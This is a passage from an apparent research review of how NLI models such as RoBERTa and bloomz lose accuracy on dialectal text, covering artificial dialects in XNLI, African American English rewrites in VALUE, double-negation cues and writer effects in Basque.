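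Part of the XNLI result follows from the method, because replacing a word also replaces its ending. If half of the endings change and 80% of content words are then replaced, only 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of content words differ from the original in their ending alone. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that real languages work similarly as their vocabularies diverge. They did not vary word order, so their results don't measure the effect of syntax.

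The XNLI results are also noisy. On the original Hindi items, bloomz7b1 scored only 51%, 17.7 points above chance. Across ten artificial dialects with the same proportion of changed words, the standard deviation of the loss was 18.1% of that margin, or about 3 points of accuracy. The researchers suggest that an NLI answer can depend on a few important words, so it matters which words change as well as how many. The answer words in the prompt were also in the test language, and results depended heavily on whether they had been altered. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from altered answer words, even where the model could still interpret the premise and hypothesis correctly.

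### Grammar in African American English

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) found much smaller losses when they rewrote MNLI with features of African American English. Their rules dropped auxiliary verbs, as in "We better than before", and changed verb forms, as in "She study linguistics". They also replaced words using a list of about 2,000 pairs. For each type of grammatical change that fluent speakers checked, the majority accepted at least 91% of the samples.

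RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary MNLI, scored 83.6% on the original items, 83.0% after the grammatical changes and 82.8% after the changes to both grammar and words. Grammar accounted for most of this small loss. On a smaller set that speakers had checked or rewritten, RoBERTa scored 82.1%. When the researchers added dialect versions of the training data, its score on that set rose to 83.3%, while its score on standard English rose only to 83.8%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from features that were missing from its original fine-tuning data.

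Overlap may have fallen as well. When the word list offered several replacements, the program chose one at random, so the same word could become "prob" in the premise and "prolly" in the hypothesis. A separate analysis of individual features changed only the hypothesis, which reduces overlap directly. In that analysis, new vocabulary turned 5.9% of RoBERTa's correct answers into errors, and about half of those errors were false "neutral" answers. Either an overlap bias or unfamiliar words would cause such errors.

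### Clues with a different meaning

Dialect grammar can also change which words in a hypothesis hint at its label, most likely through negation. In standard English datasets, "no" and "nothing" often appear in hypotheses labeled as contradictions. Many dialects use two negative words to express one negation, as in "He don't have no camera" for "He doesn't have a camera". The added "no" doesn't change the meaning, but a model may treat it as a sign of contradiction.

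When Ziems and colleagues made this change to hypotheses that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, 43 of 625 answers became wrong. False contradictions made up 29 of those errors (67%), compared with 38% of the errors with new vocabulary. RoBERTa may have used the extra negative word as a clue to contradiction. It may also have treated the two negatives as cancelling out, which would turn many entailments into contradictions. But that explanation fits less well with the 16 neutral items that RoBERTa labelled as contradictions, because the opposite of a neutral hypothesis is usually neutral too. In one of them, the premise was that each state is different, and the hypothesis was that you can cross a state "and not see no resemblance".

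These numbers are small, and the extra word also changed the overlap slightly. A better test would add double negatives to both sentences and compare a model trained on ordinary MNLI with one trained on data where negation does not predict the label.

### New writers

A new test set often has new writers, whose habits may not match the clues in the training data. Basque models usually learn NLI from machine-translated MNLI, and Azurmendi and colleagues note that the translation keeps some characteristics of the English original. This mismatch may have lowered scores on the native Basque items, but those items differ from the translated ones in other ways too. To isolate the writers' effect, researchers would need different people to write hypotheses for the same premises and labels in the same variety of the language.

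The speaker-checked set in *VALUE* doesn't provide that comparison. RoBERTa scored 0.7 points lower on it than on the full rule-generated set, but this may be because the smaller set contains harder items rather than because speakers write in ways the rules miss. Speakers supplied their own wording for only 930 of its 4,419 items, and the full set had 9,682 items.
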